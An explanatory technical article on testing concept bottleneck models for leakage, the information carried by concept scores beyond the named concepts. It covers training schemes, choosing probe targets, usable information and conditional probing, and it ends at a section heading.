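# Probing concept bottleneck activations for information outside the named concepts

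## What a concept bottleneck is and how extra information gets into it

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes predictions in two stages. The first stage turns an input, such as a photograph, into scores for a fixed list of concepts that people chose and named in advance. The second stage computes the prediction from those scores alone. The layer of scores is the bottleneck. Because each unit in it is labeled with a concept, a person can see which concepts a prediction was based on and overwrite a score that is clearly wrong.

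Bird identification is the usual example of a concept bottleneck. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a dataset of 11,788 bird photographs and 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained networks to predict first the attributes and then which of 200 species the photograph shows. The concept encoder predicts the attributes, and the task head predicts the species. To convert an ordinary image classifier, they only had to resize one layer to one unit per concept and add a loss term that trains each unit to match its concept. Their best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate than a comparable network without concepts, misclassifying 19.9% of the birds instead of 17.5%. Overwriting a concept score and observing the new species prediction is called an intervention.

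A unit named "black wings" may hold more than an estimate of whether the wings are black. To find out, a researcher can freeze the model and collect its bottleneck activations, the numbers that the concept layer produces for each input. The researcher then trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations a label that the layer should not carry, called the target label. One possible target is whether there is water behind the bird, which is also called a nuisance because no named concept covers it. Koh and colleagues used probes for the opposite purpose, to look for bird attributes in the hidden layers of an ordinary bird classifier. Their linear probes got 9% of the attributes wrong, while the CBMs got 3% wrong.

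### Training schemes and types of bottleneck

Koh and colleagues set out three ways to train the two stages, and the choice affects what ends up in the middle.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts from photographs, the task head learns to predict the species from the true concept values, and the two meet only at test time. Sequential training produces the same encoder, but the task head then learns from the encoder's predicted scores. In joint training both parts learn at once, by minimising a single sum:

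task loss + λ × concept loss

The number λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. The model becomes an ordinary classifier with concept names on one layer as λ shrinks towards zero, and approaches the sequential model as λ grows without limit.

Models also differ in what they pass to the task head. The raw output for a yes/no concept is a logit, a real number of any size. The sigmoid function converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95. A sigmoid bottleneck passes on the probability, and a logit bottleneck passes on the logit; both are soft. A hard bottleneck passes on only the rounded yes or no. An embedding bottleneck gives every concept a whole vector, which can hold far more information. In *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), the network computes one vector for "concept present" and one for "concept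 absent", then mixes them in proportion to the concept's predicted probability.

When comparing papers, it is easy to miss whether a model uses concept logits or probabilities, and what the paper means by "hard". Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models use logits. Their joint model had a species error of 19.9% with logits and 22.4% with probabilities. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) use "hard" only for models with both binary concepts and independent training.

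### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is. For a yes/no label that is true with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. A label that is true half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one true 80% of the time has 0.72 bits. The mutual information between a label and some activations is how much seeing the activations lowers the label's entropy, on average.

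A classifier's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Over the whole population, it cannot fall below the label's entropy given the activations. Subtracting a probe's cross-entropy from the label's entropy therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the label, apart from sampling error. The probe may still understate how much information the layer holds about the label.

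Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that half the birds in a collection have webbed feet. Water is behind 80% of the web-footed birds and behind 20% of the others. A CBM has a unit for "webbed feet" with these scores:

| Photograph | Share of collection | Score for "webbed feet" |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet, water behind | 40% | 0.95 |
| Webbed feet, land behind | 10% | 0.85 |
| No webbed feet, water behind | 10% | 0.15 |
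| No webbed feet, land behind | 40% | 0.05 |

Across the collection, the background has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the true concept value reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the concept carries 0.28 bits of information about the background, because webbed feet make a water background more likely. The score carries the full bit, because each of its four values occurs with only one background. The difference of 0.72 bits is leakage, which means information in the bottleneck activations beyond what the true values of the named concepts carry. A probe flexible enough to tell the four values apart could identify the background of every photograph, while someone who knew only the true concept would be right 80% of the time. Concept accuracy does not reveal this leakage, because rounding the scores still gives the right concept every time.

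Papers differ on what the extra information must be about. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes task leakage, where a unit's activation carries more information about the task label than the true concept does, and inter-concept leakage, where it carries more about another concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, count as leakage any information about the input that the named concepts do not account for. By this broader definition, information about the water background is leakage whether or not it helps identify the species.

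The wider view counts even justified uncertainty about a concept as leakage, which may seem harsh. If reeds hide the bird's feet, the appropriate score for "webbed feet" is somewhere near the middle, and that score reveals that the feet are out of sight, which the true concept does not. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, regard such uncertainty as legitimate content and tried to keep it while removing other extra information.

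### What the concept loss leaves open

A unit can hold four distinct values when two would do because ordinary CBM training does nothing to prevent it. As Almudévar and colleagues point out, minimising the concept cross-entropy amounts to maximising the mutual information between a unit and its concept. This encourages the unit to carry information about the concept but doesn't limit what else it carries. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire photograph and still meet its objective. To rule this out, training would also have to ensure that the activation reveals nothing more about the input once the concept's true value is known, and the standard losses have no term for this.

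For a plain sigmoid unit, however, the score is itself the concept prediction, so moving it away from the best prediction raises the concept loss slightly. If the unit gave 0.95 to every web-footed bird and 0.05 to every other bird, its concept loss would be 0.074 bits per photograph. With the four values in the table, the loss is 0.106 bits, about 0.03 bits higher, and the unit carries 0.72 bits more information about the background. In an embedding bottleneck, even this small increase in loss can disappear, because a vector has directions that do not affect the predicted concept.

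Information outside the named concepts can get into the bottleneck in two ways. It can remain from the input because nothing removed it, or training on the task loss can lead the model to encode it.

### Leakage from an encoder that never saw the task

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested whether sequential training keeps extra information out of the concepts, using concepts that could not help with the task. Sequential training might be expected to keep it out because the encoder finishes learning before the task is introduced.

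The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, with equal numbers of each. The two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", but every 4 and 5 was left out of both the training and test data. The correct value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image, which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A classifier that received the true concept values could only guess, with 50% accuracy.

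The encoder was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and a sigmoid output for each concept. Mahinpei and colleagues trained it on the concept labels alone and froze it. They then trained a second network of the same design, effectively a probe, to predict parity from the two concept probabilities. It classified 69% of the test images correctly.

The 69% is a single figure with no spread attached, but Lockhart and colleagues got much the same when they repeated the experiment. In place of the second network they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image after the three training images with the most similar scores, so that no one need wonder whether a network had trained properly. Over ten runs it averaged 67.3% on the soft scores and 50.5% on scores rounded to yes or no. (They give the missing digits as 3 and 4, which does not affect the argument.)

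They also ran a version with no digits missing. There, true concept values determine the parity of about a fifth of the images and the rest must be guessed, so the best expected accuracy from those values is roughly 60%. Accuracy was 59.6% with hard scores and 64.2% with soft scores. The surplus was about 5 percentage points when the data contained real examples of the concepts, down from about 17 in the version with missing digits. Leaving out digits therefore probably produces an unusually large effect.

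A soft score can carry extra information because it reflects how far an input lies from the encoder's decision surface, the boundary in input space where its answer changes from "no" to "yes". In the simplest encoder, a single layer with weights w, the logit is w·x + b, which is proportional to the signed distance from that boundary. When the data contain no 4s, the encoder can achieve a low concept loss by placing the boundary beyond all the images. Every image then lies on the "no" side, but at different distances, and the sigmoid preserves their order. A constant score of zero would give an even lower loss, but training only gets close to it, and another classifier can use the small differences that remain.

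Mahinpei and colleagues checked this by computing the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most, and comparing it with the two scores. The correlation was −0.72 for "is 4" and −0.67 for "is 5". That direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The scores thus roughly tracked a direction that happens to separate odd digits from even ones in this collection. If parity had been unrelated to that direction, the same encoder would have retained just as much information about the images, but the parity test would have missed most of it.

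None of this depends on concepts being absent. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset of four vertically stacked clusters of points. The concept was whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters, and the task label alternated from the bottom cluster to the top, much like the backgrounds in the webbed-feet table. The concept is easy to learn but useless for the task, and hard scores gave 49.5% accuracy. Soft scores gave 85.6% because they also reflect a point's distance from the boundary, which distinguishes the inner clusters from the outer ones.

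How much of the layout survives depends on the network's design as well as the data. In a synthetic task with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the true concepts predicted the task label with 74.5% accuracy and the raw features with 99.3%. Scores from a sequentially trained encoder predicted it with 95.9% accuracy, although the encoder identified the correct concept only 87.0% of the time. The encoder had done little more than stretch the original layout. Label accuracy dropped to 89.5% when they put a sigmoid on the encoder's outputs, which squeezes distant points together. The concepts were the same in both cases, so the accuracy depends on more than the concepts. The meaning of a concept doesn't matter much either, since they found the same kind of leakage with concepts they had defined at random.

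### When the task loss pushes information in

Joint training also rewards the encoder for putting extra information into the concept scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, explains this with a model that must tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail", which are true of both animals. The encoder can score fur slightly higher than tail for cats, and tail slightly higher than fur for dogs. This raises the concept loss a little, since both scores should be as high as possible, but it greatly lowers the task loss, because the task head can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. Training favours this encoding because it lowers the sum of the losses, and a small λ strengthens the incentive.

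Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured how much extra information can get into a bottleneck in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* Their task was to predict arthritis severity from knee x-rays by way of ten clinical concepts. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck and compared each with an "oracle" that predicts severity from that concept's true value. If the bottleneck carried only its concept, the model should not do much better than the oracle.

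| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle (true concepts) | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The errors are root mean square errors, so lower is better. With the tenth concept alone, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44, nearly as low as the joint model's error with all ten concepts. A single unit, named for one clinical concept, gave the joint model most of the accuracy it had with the whole layer.

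Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential and independent models as similar to the oracle, and attribute this to the lack of any incentive to learn the target before the concept layer. That description is fair in comparison with the joint model, but the sequential model's error was equal to or lower than the oracle's on all ten concepts, by as much as 0.09. A small gap like this would be expected if soft scores retain some of the data's structure without being trained to.

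The weight λ controls how strongly the task loss influences training. On the bird data, Havasi and colleagues found that a joint model got every concept right in 47.7% of photographs at λ = 1 but in only 0.1% at λ = 0.01, while species accuracy rose from 75.4% to 82.1%. A model that gets at least one concept wrong for almost every bird, yet identifies species more accurately, must be using information other than the named concepts. Averaging the error over individual concepts can hide this entirely. In a separate training run, also with λ = 0.01, Koh and colleagues recorded an average concept error of 3.1% for their joint model, slightly lower than the 3.4% for the independent one.

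Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ, which strengthens concept supervision, reduces leakage in soft and logit models until it levels off above zero. Raising λ further tends to make training fail. The remaining leakage makes sense if strong supervision weakens the incentive to leak but doesn't change the geometry of soft scores.

The incentive to leak information is strongest when the concept set is incomplete. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as incomplete when knowing every concept still leaves some uncertainty about the task label (H(Y | C) > 0). If the photograph contains information that would reduce that uncertainty, a jointly trained model can lower its task loss by encoding that information in the named units. Mahinpei and colleagues withheld a concept from a jointly trained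 model and found that it compensated almost completely. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets in real datasets are normally incomplete and that some leakage is therefore worth having, but others dispute this.

Rounding the concept scores to yes or no blocks most of this leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat hard, independently trained models as free of leakage by definition. Under the definition used here, a small amount remains because hard units misclassify some images. If a "webbed feet" unit gives false positives mainly when there is water in the picture, its yes/no values still carry some information about the background.

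A probe on the concept scores of a soft bottleneck must return the same result under independent and sequential training, because the two schemes share one encoder and differ only in how the task head learns. A developer's report of independent training means that the task head learned from true concept values, but the scores it receives at test time may still be as leaky as those in the parity experiment.

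## Choosing the labels to probe

A probe detects only information about its target label, as the parity experiment illustrated. Anyone testing a bottleneck therefore has to decide what information it should not contain. A result is positive if the probe predicts the label better than the true concept values would allow, but the implications of a positive result depend on the kind of label.

| Target label | Example | What a positive result would mean |
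|---|---|---|
| The task label | Species of bird | The scores identify the species better than the named concepts can |
| An attribute withheld from the concept set | Leg colour, if no unit has that name | The layer carries a describable feature that users can neither see nor correct |
| A nuisance relevant to the task | Water behind the bird | The layer carries context that helps now and may mislead elsewhere |
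| A nuisance irrelevant to the task | The direction the bird faces | The encoder passes on details that training gave it no reason to keep |
| Another named concept | Beak shape, from the "webbed feet" unit | Overwriting one unit may disturb what the model holds about another concept |
| A protected attribute | Sex, in photographs of people | The layer reveals the attribute although no concept names it |
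| A signal planted by the tester | A grey level added to the background | The layer lets through a known signal that the concepts exclude |

These kinds of label overlap. A withheld attribute usually helps with the task too, and a person's sex may be relevant to one task but not another.

### The task label and the other named concepts

The task label is the easiest target to probe because every CBM dataset already includes it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses only this label to define leakage, as the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor working from the true concepts. This measure could miss leakage if the model's task head used the concept scores poorly, so a separate probe is safer.

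In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) ran such probes on CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used. They first gave classifiers the attributes that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, while a linear probe on the concept scores of a jointly trained CBM did so 57.2% of the time. The annotations contain mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but those mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the whole 20-point gap. The result doesn't show what the extra information is. It could be the background, the bird's overall build or the exact shade of its wings.

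A species probe would also succeed whether the leakage was benign or harmful, so its success doesn't show that the model has a problem. Espinosa Zarlenga reduced the CUB concepts to 22 and compared an independently trained CBM with a hybrid that had 500 extra, unnamed units. He trained the hybrid to predict the species correctly with the true concept values in place. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, but the hybrid identified 73.3% of the species and the independent model 47.6%. He calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the concepts leave out about the task and the information about each concept stays in the part of the layer that an intervention overwrites.

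Probing for other named concepts is a more direct test for unwanted information. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts task leakage if it is well controlled but regards leakage between concepts as always undesirable. Such probing only makes sense on a single unit or a subset of units, since the layer as a whole is supposed to encode every concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, showed that one concept's unit can also encode the values of other concepts. They made up scores for five correlated yes/no concepts. In the clean version, a concept that was present got a random score between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one got a score between 0 and 0.05. In the contaminated version, they divided each of these ranges into 16 slices, one for each combination of the other four concepts. Rounding a score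 gives the correct value for its own concept in both versions, but in the contaminated version the other four can also be read from it. Their impurity measure, which compares how well a concept's score predicts the other concepts with how well its true label predicts them, was 4.7% for the clean scores and 22.6% for the contaminated ones.

A model can leak little about the task label or between concepts and still encode a good deal of other information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four designs, each trained once. An energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and labels fit together, scored 0.0017 for task-label leakage and 0.0000 for leakage between concepts, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary CBM. It predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so encoding the label in its concept predictions would have helped little.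 But Almudévar and colleagues probed for nuisances on other datasets and found that energy-based models were among the leakiest they tested.

### Splitting a dataset into concepts and nuisances

Almudévar and colleagues give a good example of choosing targets deliberately. They took five datasets with more labels than a CBM needs, used some labels as concepts and reserved others for probing. They also separated the nuisances that help determine the task label from those independent of it.

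| Dataset | Task label | Named concepts | Relevant nuisances | Irrelevant nuisances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Object shape | Object colour, object size, camera height, background colour | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
| Shapes3D | Object shape | Object colour, scale | Floor colour, wall colour | Orientation |
| CIFAR-10 | One of 10 classes | 64 of 143 attributes | The other 79 | None |
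| CUB | One of 200 bird species | 12 of 27 attribute groups | The other 15 groups | None |
| AwA2 | One of 50 animal classes | 20 of 85 attributes | The other 65 | None |

CIFAR-10, CUB and AwA2 have no task-irrelevant factors to probe, because nearly all their attributes correlate with the class. If a probe succeeds on these datasets, we can't tell whether training encouraged the model to encode the information or merely failed to remove it. Only MPI3D and Shapes3D, whose scenes vary along a few known factors, let us distinguish the two.

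In those two datasets, though, the "relevant" nuisances, such as floor colour, are related to the object's shape only because Almudévar and colleagues deleted images until each combination of concepts and relevant nuisances occurred with only one shape. A positive result for these nuisances could therefore be misleading. Suppose that the layer encodes the object's shape, which is plainly visible, and nothing about the floor. A probe that also receives the true concepts could infer the likely floor colours from the shape and appear to have found them in the layer. Orientation has no such link to the shape, so a positive result for it is easier to interpret.

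On CUB, the 12 groups were drawn at random for each run, so the results depend less on any one selection. Keeping groups whole also matters because if "black wings" stayed among the concepts while "white wings" became a target, the concept would reveal much of the answer.

The CIFAR-10 labels are weaker evidence than the others. The language model GPT-3 generated the attributes, and CLIP, a model that matches images to text, labelled each image by comparing it with each attribute and its negation. A probe trained on these labels tests whether the layer can be used to predict CLIP's labels, which may differ from the labels a person would give.

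### Planting a signal

A tester who lacks a suitable label can add a signal to the images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this with dSprites, a collection of small greyscale images of squares, ellipses and hearts. They defined five yes/no concepts from the object's shape, size, rotation and position, and eight classes determined entirely by those concepts. In a random 75% of the training images, they set the background to a grey level of 0.1 times the class number, so each class had its own shade, with black for class 0. They trained one CBM on this training set and an identical one on the original images.

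On validation data, the model trained on the planted shades predicted the class more accurately than the other model, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. On a test set of original images, both still predicted the concepts with similarly high accuracy, but the model trained on the shades predicted the class poorly. The concepts fully determine the class in this dataset, so a model that gets the concepts right and the class wrong has probably learned to rely on other information in the scores.

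Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conjecture that the units had encoded the background shade along with their concepts, but they did not probe for the shade. Their supporting evidence is that this model scored higher on impurity, which concerns information about the other named concepts. This is consistent with the conjecture, because a unit that encodes the shade also encodes the class, and several concepts can be predicted from the class. A direct probe would have been stronger evidence, but it would have needed a third set of images with shades assigned at random. The background never varies in the original images, and in the altered ones it matches the class so often that a probe could predict the shade from the class.

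A planted signal is useful because the tester knows it is visible and controls what it correlates with. But it is easier to detect than most natural nuisances, so an encoder that preserves it may still lose subtler details. Adding the signal only to the probe images, after training, tests whether the encoder passes it on. It doesn't show whether training would have led the model to encode it.

### Protected attributes

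Probes for sex, race and age are common on ordinary networks, but published examples on concept layers are rare. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. They used 20,792 photographs of people performing actions, taken from the ImSitu dataset. GPT-3 generated the concepts and CLIP scored them. To find concepts associated with gender, they trained a classifier to predict gender from the concept scores, which amounts to a probe of the concept layer.

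They report only the ten concepts with the largest weights for each gender, and no accuracy. The list for men includes "a necktie" and "a football" but also "clay" and "a mat", and the list for women includes "a blouse" and "a nurse" but also "a goal" and "a mixer". Without an accuracy and a baseline, we can't tell how much the layer reveals. Some of these concepts would also predict gender without any leakage, because a correct necktie score makes it more likely that the person is a man.

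Tong and colleagues calculated their bias figures from the model's final predictions. They first added random errors to the true action labels until the labels matched the model's performance. They then measured how well the predicted actions reveal the person's gender and subtracted how well the altered labels reveal it. The difference, called bias amplification, was 8.2% for the CBM and 8.7% for a comparable network without concepts.

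A CBM's predictions depend on the image only through the concept scores, so any gender information in the predictions must also be in the scores. But the scores may hold much more, because the task head can ignore information that doesn't help its predictions. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found small fairness gaps alongside strong demographic information in the representations of chest X-ray models without concept layers. Low bias in the predictions therefore doesn't show that the scores contain little gender information, so a probe is still needed.

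Being able to recover a sensitive attribute from a model's activations is already a privacy concern, but it doesn't show that the attribute changed a decision. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (2021) imagines a loan model that receives neither gender nor race as inputs, and proposes probing its activations for both. If the probe performs well, the paper infers that the model has learned to discriminate by proxy. But an applicant's occupation may reveal gender even if the model uses occupation only to estimate income.

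### Three tests for a label

Before training a probe, a tester should check that the label can be inferred from the input, that the named concepts do not already determine it, and that it varies across the probe data.

The usual check on the input is to train a classifier to predict the label directly from it. If no classifier can do this, a failed probe on the bottleneck is not evidence that the bottleneck removed the information. But a classifier may fail even when the input contains the information. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) found that networks could identify sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray and do well on most other attributes, but not on race or marital status. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), linear probes on three image encoders recovered race from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.78. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a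 random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The two papers used different data, which may explain part of the change. Still, dropping race from the labels to probe in 2020 would have been a mistake.

If the named concepts already determine the label, the scores can't add any information about it, and this is easy to miss. The usual CUB labels give every photograph of a species the same attributes, so the true values of all 112 concepts identify the species, and a probe on the scores could never predict it better than those values do. Something similar may explain why Almudévar and colleagues measured only a few percent of leakage on CUB and AwA2, since the concepts they kept probably determine most of the attributes they withheld.

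A label that partly correlates with information the representation is supposed to carry, such as the named concepts in a CBM, can inflate a probe's accuracy. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) describes probes that predict writers' race from representations trained to classify sentiment. Accuracy was 64.5% on data that balanced race against sentiment and 73.5% on unbalanced data, where the probe could use sentiment, the permitted information, as a clue to race. A classifier trained directly on the texts reached 83.9%.

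The remaining check is how accurately the label can be guessed without the activations. If 95% of the photographs show land behind the bird, a probe that always predicts "land" is right 95% of the time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, therefore recommends comparing the accuracy of an inferred attribute with its overall frequency and with what related features reveal. In the ImSitu photographs, for example, men make up 51.9% of the people, but within a single action the more common gender accounts for 61.5% on average. A probe with 60% accuracy would beat the first figure but do worse than guessing the more common gender for each action.

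The label used to probe a bottleneck has to vary among inputs with the same concept values. For example, if webbed feet are a named concept, background is a useless label in a dataset that shows every web-footed bird against water and every other bird against land, because the concept already determines the background.

### When a unit carries the degree of its own concept

Suppose annotators have marked each bird's wings as long or not long, and the score of the "long wings" unit keeps rising with wing length among the birds marked long. The score then contains more information than the label does, but that information is still about wings, and people disagree about whether it counts as leakage.

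Almudévar and colleagues require I(Z; X | C) = 0, where Z is the unit's activation, X the input and C the unit's concept. Under this strict definition, wing length is outside information for a unit with a yes/no concept, and the unit must not reveal it. But this depends on how the concept was recorded. Almudévar and colleagues' own training method pushes a yes/no unit towards one of two fixed values, but it pushes a unit for a numerical concept towards a value proportional to the number. If the annotators had recorded wing length in centimetres, the unit would be meant to encode the same variation.

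Datasets often create this problem by cutting a scale in two. One dSprites concept is true if the object is in the first 16 of 32 horizontal positions. The AwA2 labels come from continuous attributes cut off at 0.5.

Saralajew and colleagues are more lenient. They don't treat every species accuracy above 37.5% as a fault, partly because a network may pick up graded visual evidence that yes/no labels miss. Another of their experiments suggests that such graded evidence is not the main source of the extra information, at least on CUB. When they trained concept units on features that each came from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels instead of the whole image, the species accuracy of a probe on the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. A small patch is enough to show how brown a head is, so much of the lost information probably came from elsewhere in the picture. But a long wing may not fit into the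 patch, and concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%, so some legitimate evidence must have been lost too.

It makes sense to treat degree as a separate target. A tester can measure wing length, probe for it only among birds with the same yes/no value, and report the result separately from other leakage. The measurements also help with other targets: if the "long wings" unit predicts a bird's sex only because males have longer wings, the advantage should disappear once the comparison includes wing length.

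Degree should not be exempt altogether, because users are likely to read a score as the probability that the concept is present. If the score also tracks length, 0.6 might come from a clearly visible wing of medium length or from a long wing half hidden by leaves. Overwriting the score with 1 would remove the information about length in the first case and the uncertainty in the second.

### Ranking an endless list

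No list of labels can cover everything that might leak. Five yes/no properties can occur in 32 combinations, and each way of sorting those combinations into two classes defines a yes/no label, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, labels. Most of them would be meaningless to a person, but training doesn't restrict an encoder to meaningful ones.

A familiar attribute such as gender can be linked to features that testers would not expect. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a search for bias in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, that did not rely on bias labels. The search found visual features such as eyes, dark hair and foreheads, and few testers would have thought to list foreheads. No single feature correlated strongly with gender, but suppressing them together raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 10.4 percentage points.

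Concept names are also unreliable guides. Tong and colleagues removed the 46 concepts that a language model rated most biased and retrained their CBM, but this did not reduce its bias. They suspect the retrained model leaked gender through the remaining concepts.

When time is limited, the task label is the best one to probe first. Any extra information that helps with the task also helps predict this label, so a good enough probe can detect all such leaks without anyone having to name them. Protected attributes should come next, along with cues whose link to the task may not hold once the model is deployed, such as the background of a photograph. Of these, the most likely to leak are those that are plain in the input and make up for gaps in the concept set, especially after joint training.

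At least one irrelevant nuisance variable also belongs near the top of the list of labels to probe, even if nobody would mind it leaking. Training did not reward the encoder for keeping this information, so if a probe can recover it, the activations probably also contain other properties that nobody thought to list.

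## Subtracting what the named concepts already predict

In the webbed-feet collection, knowing whether a bird has webbed feet is enough to guess its background correctly 80% of the time. If a probe on the concept scores is also right 80% of the time, it may have picked up nothing except the concept. In a collection where both kinds of bird appeared against water half the time, the concept would give no clue to the background, so the same accuracy would be strong evidence of leakage. Raw accuracy combines what the concepts imply about the target label with what the activations add, and only the second part is leakage.

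Raw probe scores can be very misleading. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for a statistic that depends partly on sequencing depth, a property of the measurement. The probe's R², the share of the target's variance it explains, was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth alone gave 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. The probe recovered similar shares of the variance that the full input could explain beyond depth, 57% on the first and 52% on the second.

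### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with an intercepted message in code. The encrypted text has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is of little use to anyone who can't. They therefore measure information relative to a stated family of predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers. Two quantities define it:

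H_V(Y | X) = the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V achieves when predicting Y from X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without seeing X. The difference is the usable information that X holds about Y, in bits.

The family V must include functions that ignore their input, which a network can do by setting some weights to zero. Usable information is then never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the two can differ greatly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form may hold much information about the label, but little that is usable.

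Processing can create usable information, as decryption does, but it can never increase mutual information. In a concept bottleneck, a logit and its sigmoid have the same mutual information with any label, because each can be computed from the other, but a linear probe may extract more information from one than the other. A leakage figure therefore needs to be reported with the probes that produced it.

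Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information when the activations have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the family of predictors and typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. They assume that no predictor gives any outcome a probability too close to zero. Probes often break this assumption, and a few confident mistakes can then make an estimate very inaccurate.

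### Conditional probing

The obvious way to subtract the concepts' contribution, comparing a probe trained on the activations with one trained on the true concepts, can miss information that the concepts lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Conditional probing*. They studied language models, where researchers often ask how much a layer reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. Suppose a representation encodes the part of speech only where the word leaves it ambiguous. It holds exactly the information that the word lacks, but such ambiguity is rare, so a probe on this representation does worse than a probe on the word alone, and the subtraction gives a negative result.

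Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline and the representation, and the other receives the baseline and a row of zeros. The difference in their losses estimates the usable information that the representation Z adds to the baseline B:

I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, Z)

The representation gets no credit for repeating the baseline and no penalty for leaving parts of it out.

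In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its word embeddings, separate probes suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word embeddings fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers. In ELMo, an older model with two such layers, the separate comparison gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the difference between the layers.

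The ELMo results also show roughly how precise the method is. For sentence sentiment, the first layer scored 0.18 bits in the separate comparison and 0.17 in the conditional one. With perfectly trained probes, the conditional figure could not be lower, because a probe can always ignore the baseline. A difference of 0.01 bits is therefore within the error of this experiment.

### The procedure for a bottleneck

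For a CBM, the baseline is the set of true concept values. Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage this way, using small neural networks as the classifiers. A tester who wants to do the same can proceed as follows:

1. For every example, collect the target label, the true values of all named concepts and the bottleneck activations. Set some examples aside for testing.
2. Train a classifier to predict the target label from the true concepts alone, and record its cross-entropy on the test examples.
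3. Train another classifier on the true concepts and the activations together, and record its cross-entropy on the same examples.
4. Subtract the loss in step 3 from the loss in step 2. The result is the gain from the activations.
5. Divide the gain by the entropy of the target label.

Almudévar and colleagues call the final figure the uncertainty reduction ratio and average it over all the nuisances they test. Most software computes cross-entropy with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits. The ratio is the same in either unit, as long as the entropy and cross-entropy are both in that unit.

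Suppose the target label has an entropy of 1 bit. A classifier given the true concepts has a loss of 0.80 bits, and adding the activations lowers the loss to 0.55 bits. The gain is 0.25 bits, and the uncertainty reduction ratio is 25%. Suppose a classifier trained on the full input has a loss of 0.20 bits. The activations are computed from the input, so they could hardly have brought the loss below that. At most 0.60 bits were therefore available beyond the concepts, and the activations supplied 42% of that amount.

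Now suppose a probe on the activations alone has a loss of 0.82 bits, perhaps because the encoder often gets the concepts wrong. Comparing this with the loss of 0.80 bits from the true concepts would suggest that nothing had leaked, even though adding the activations to the true concepts lowers the loss by a quarter of a bit.

### Results by architecture

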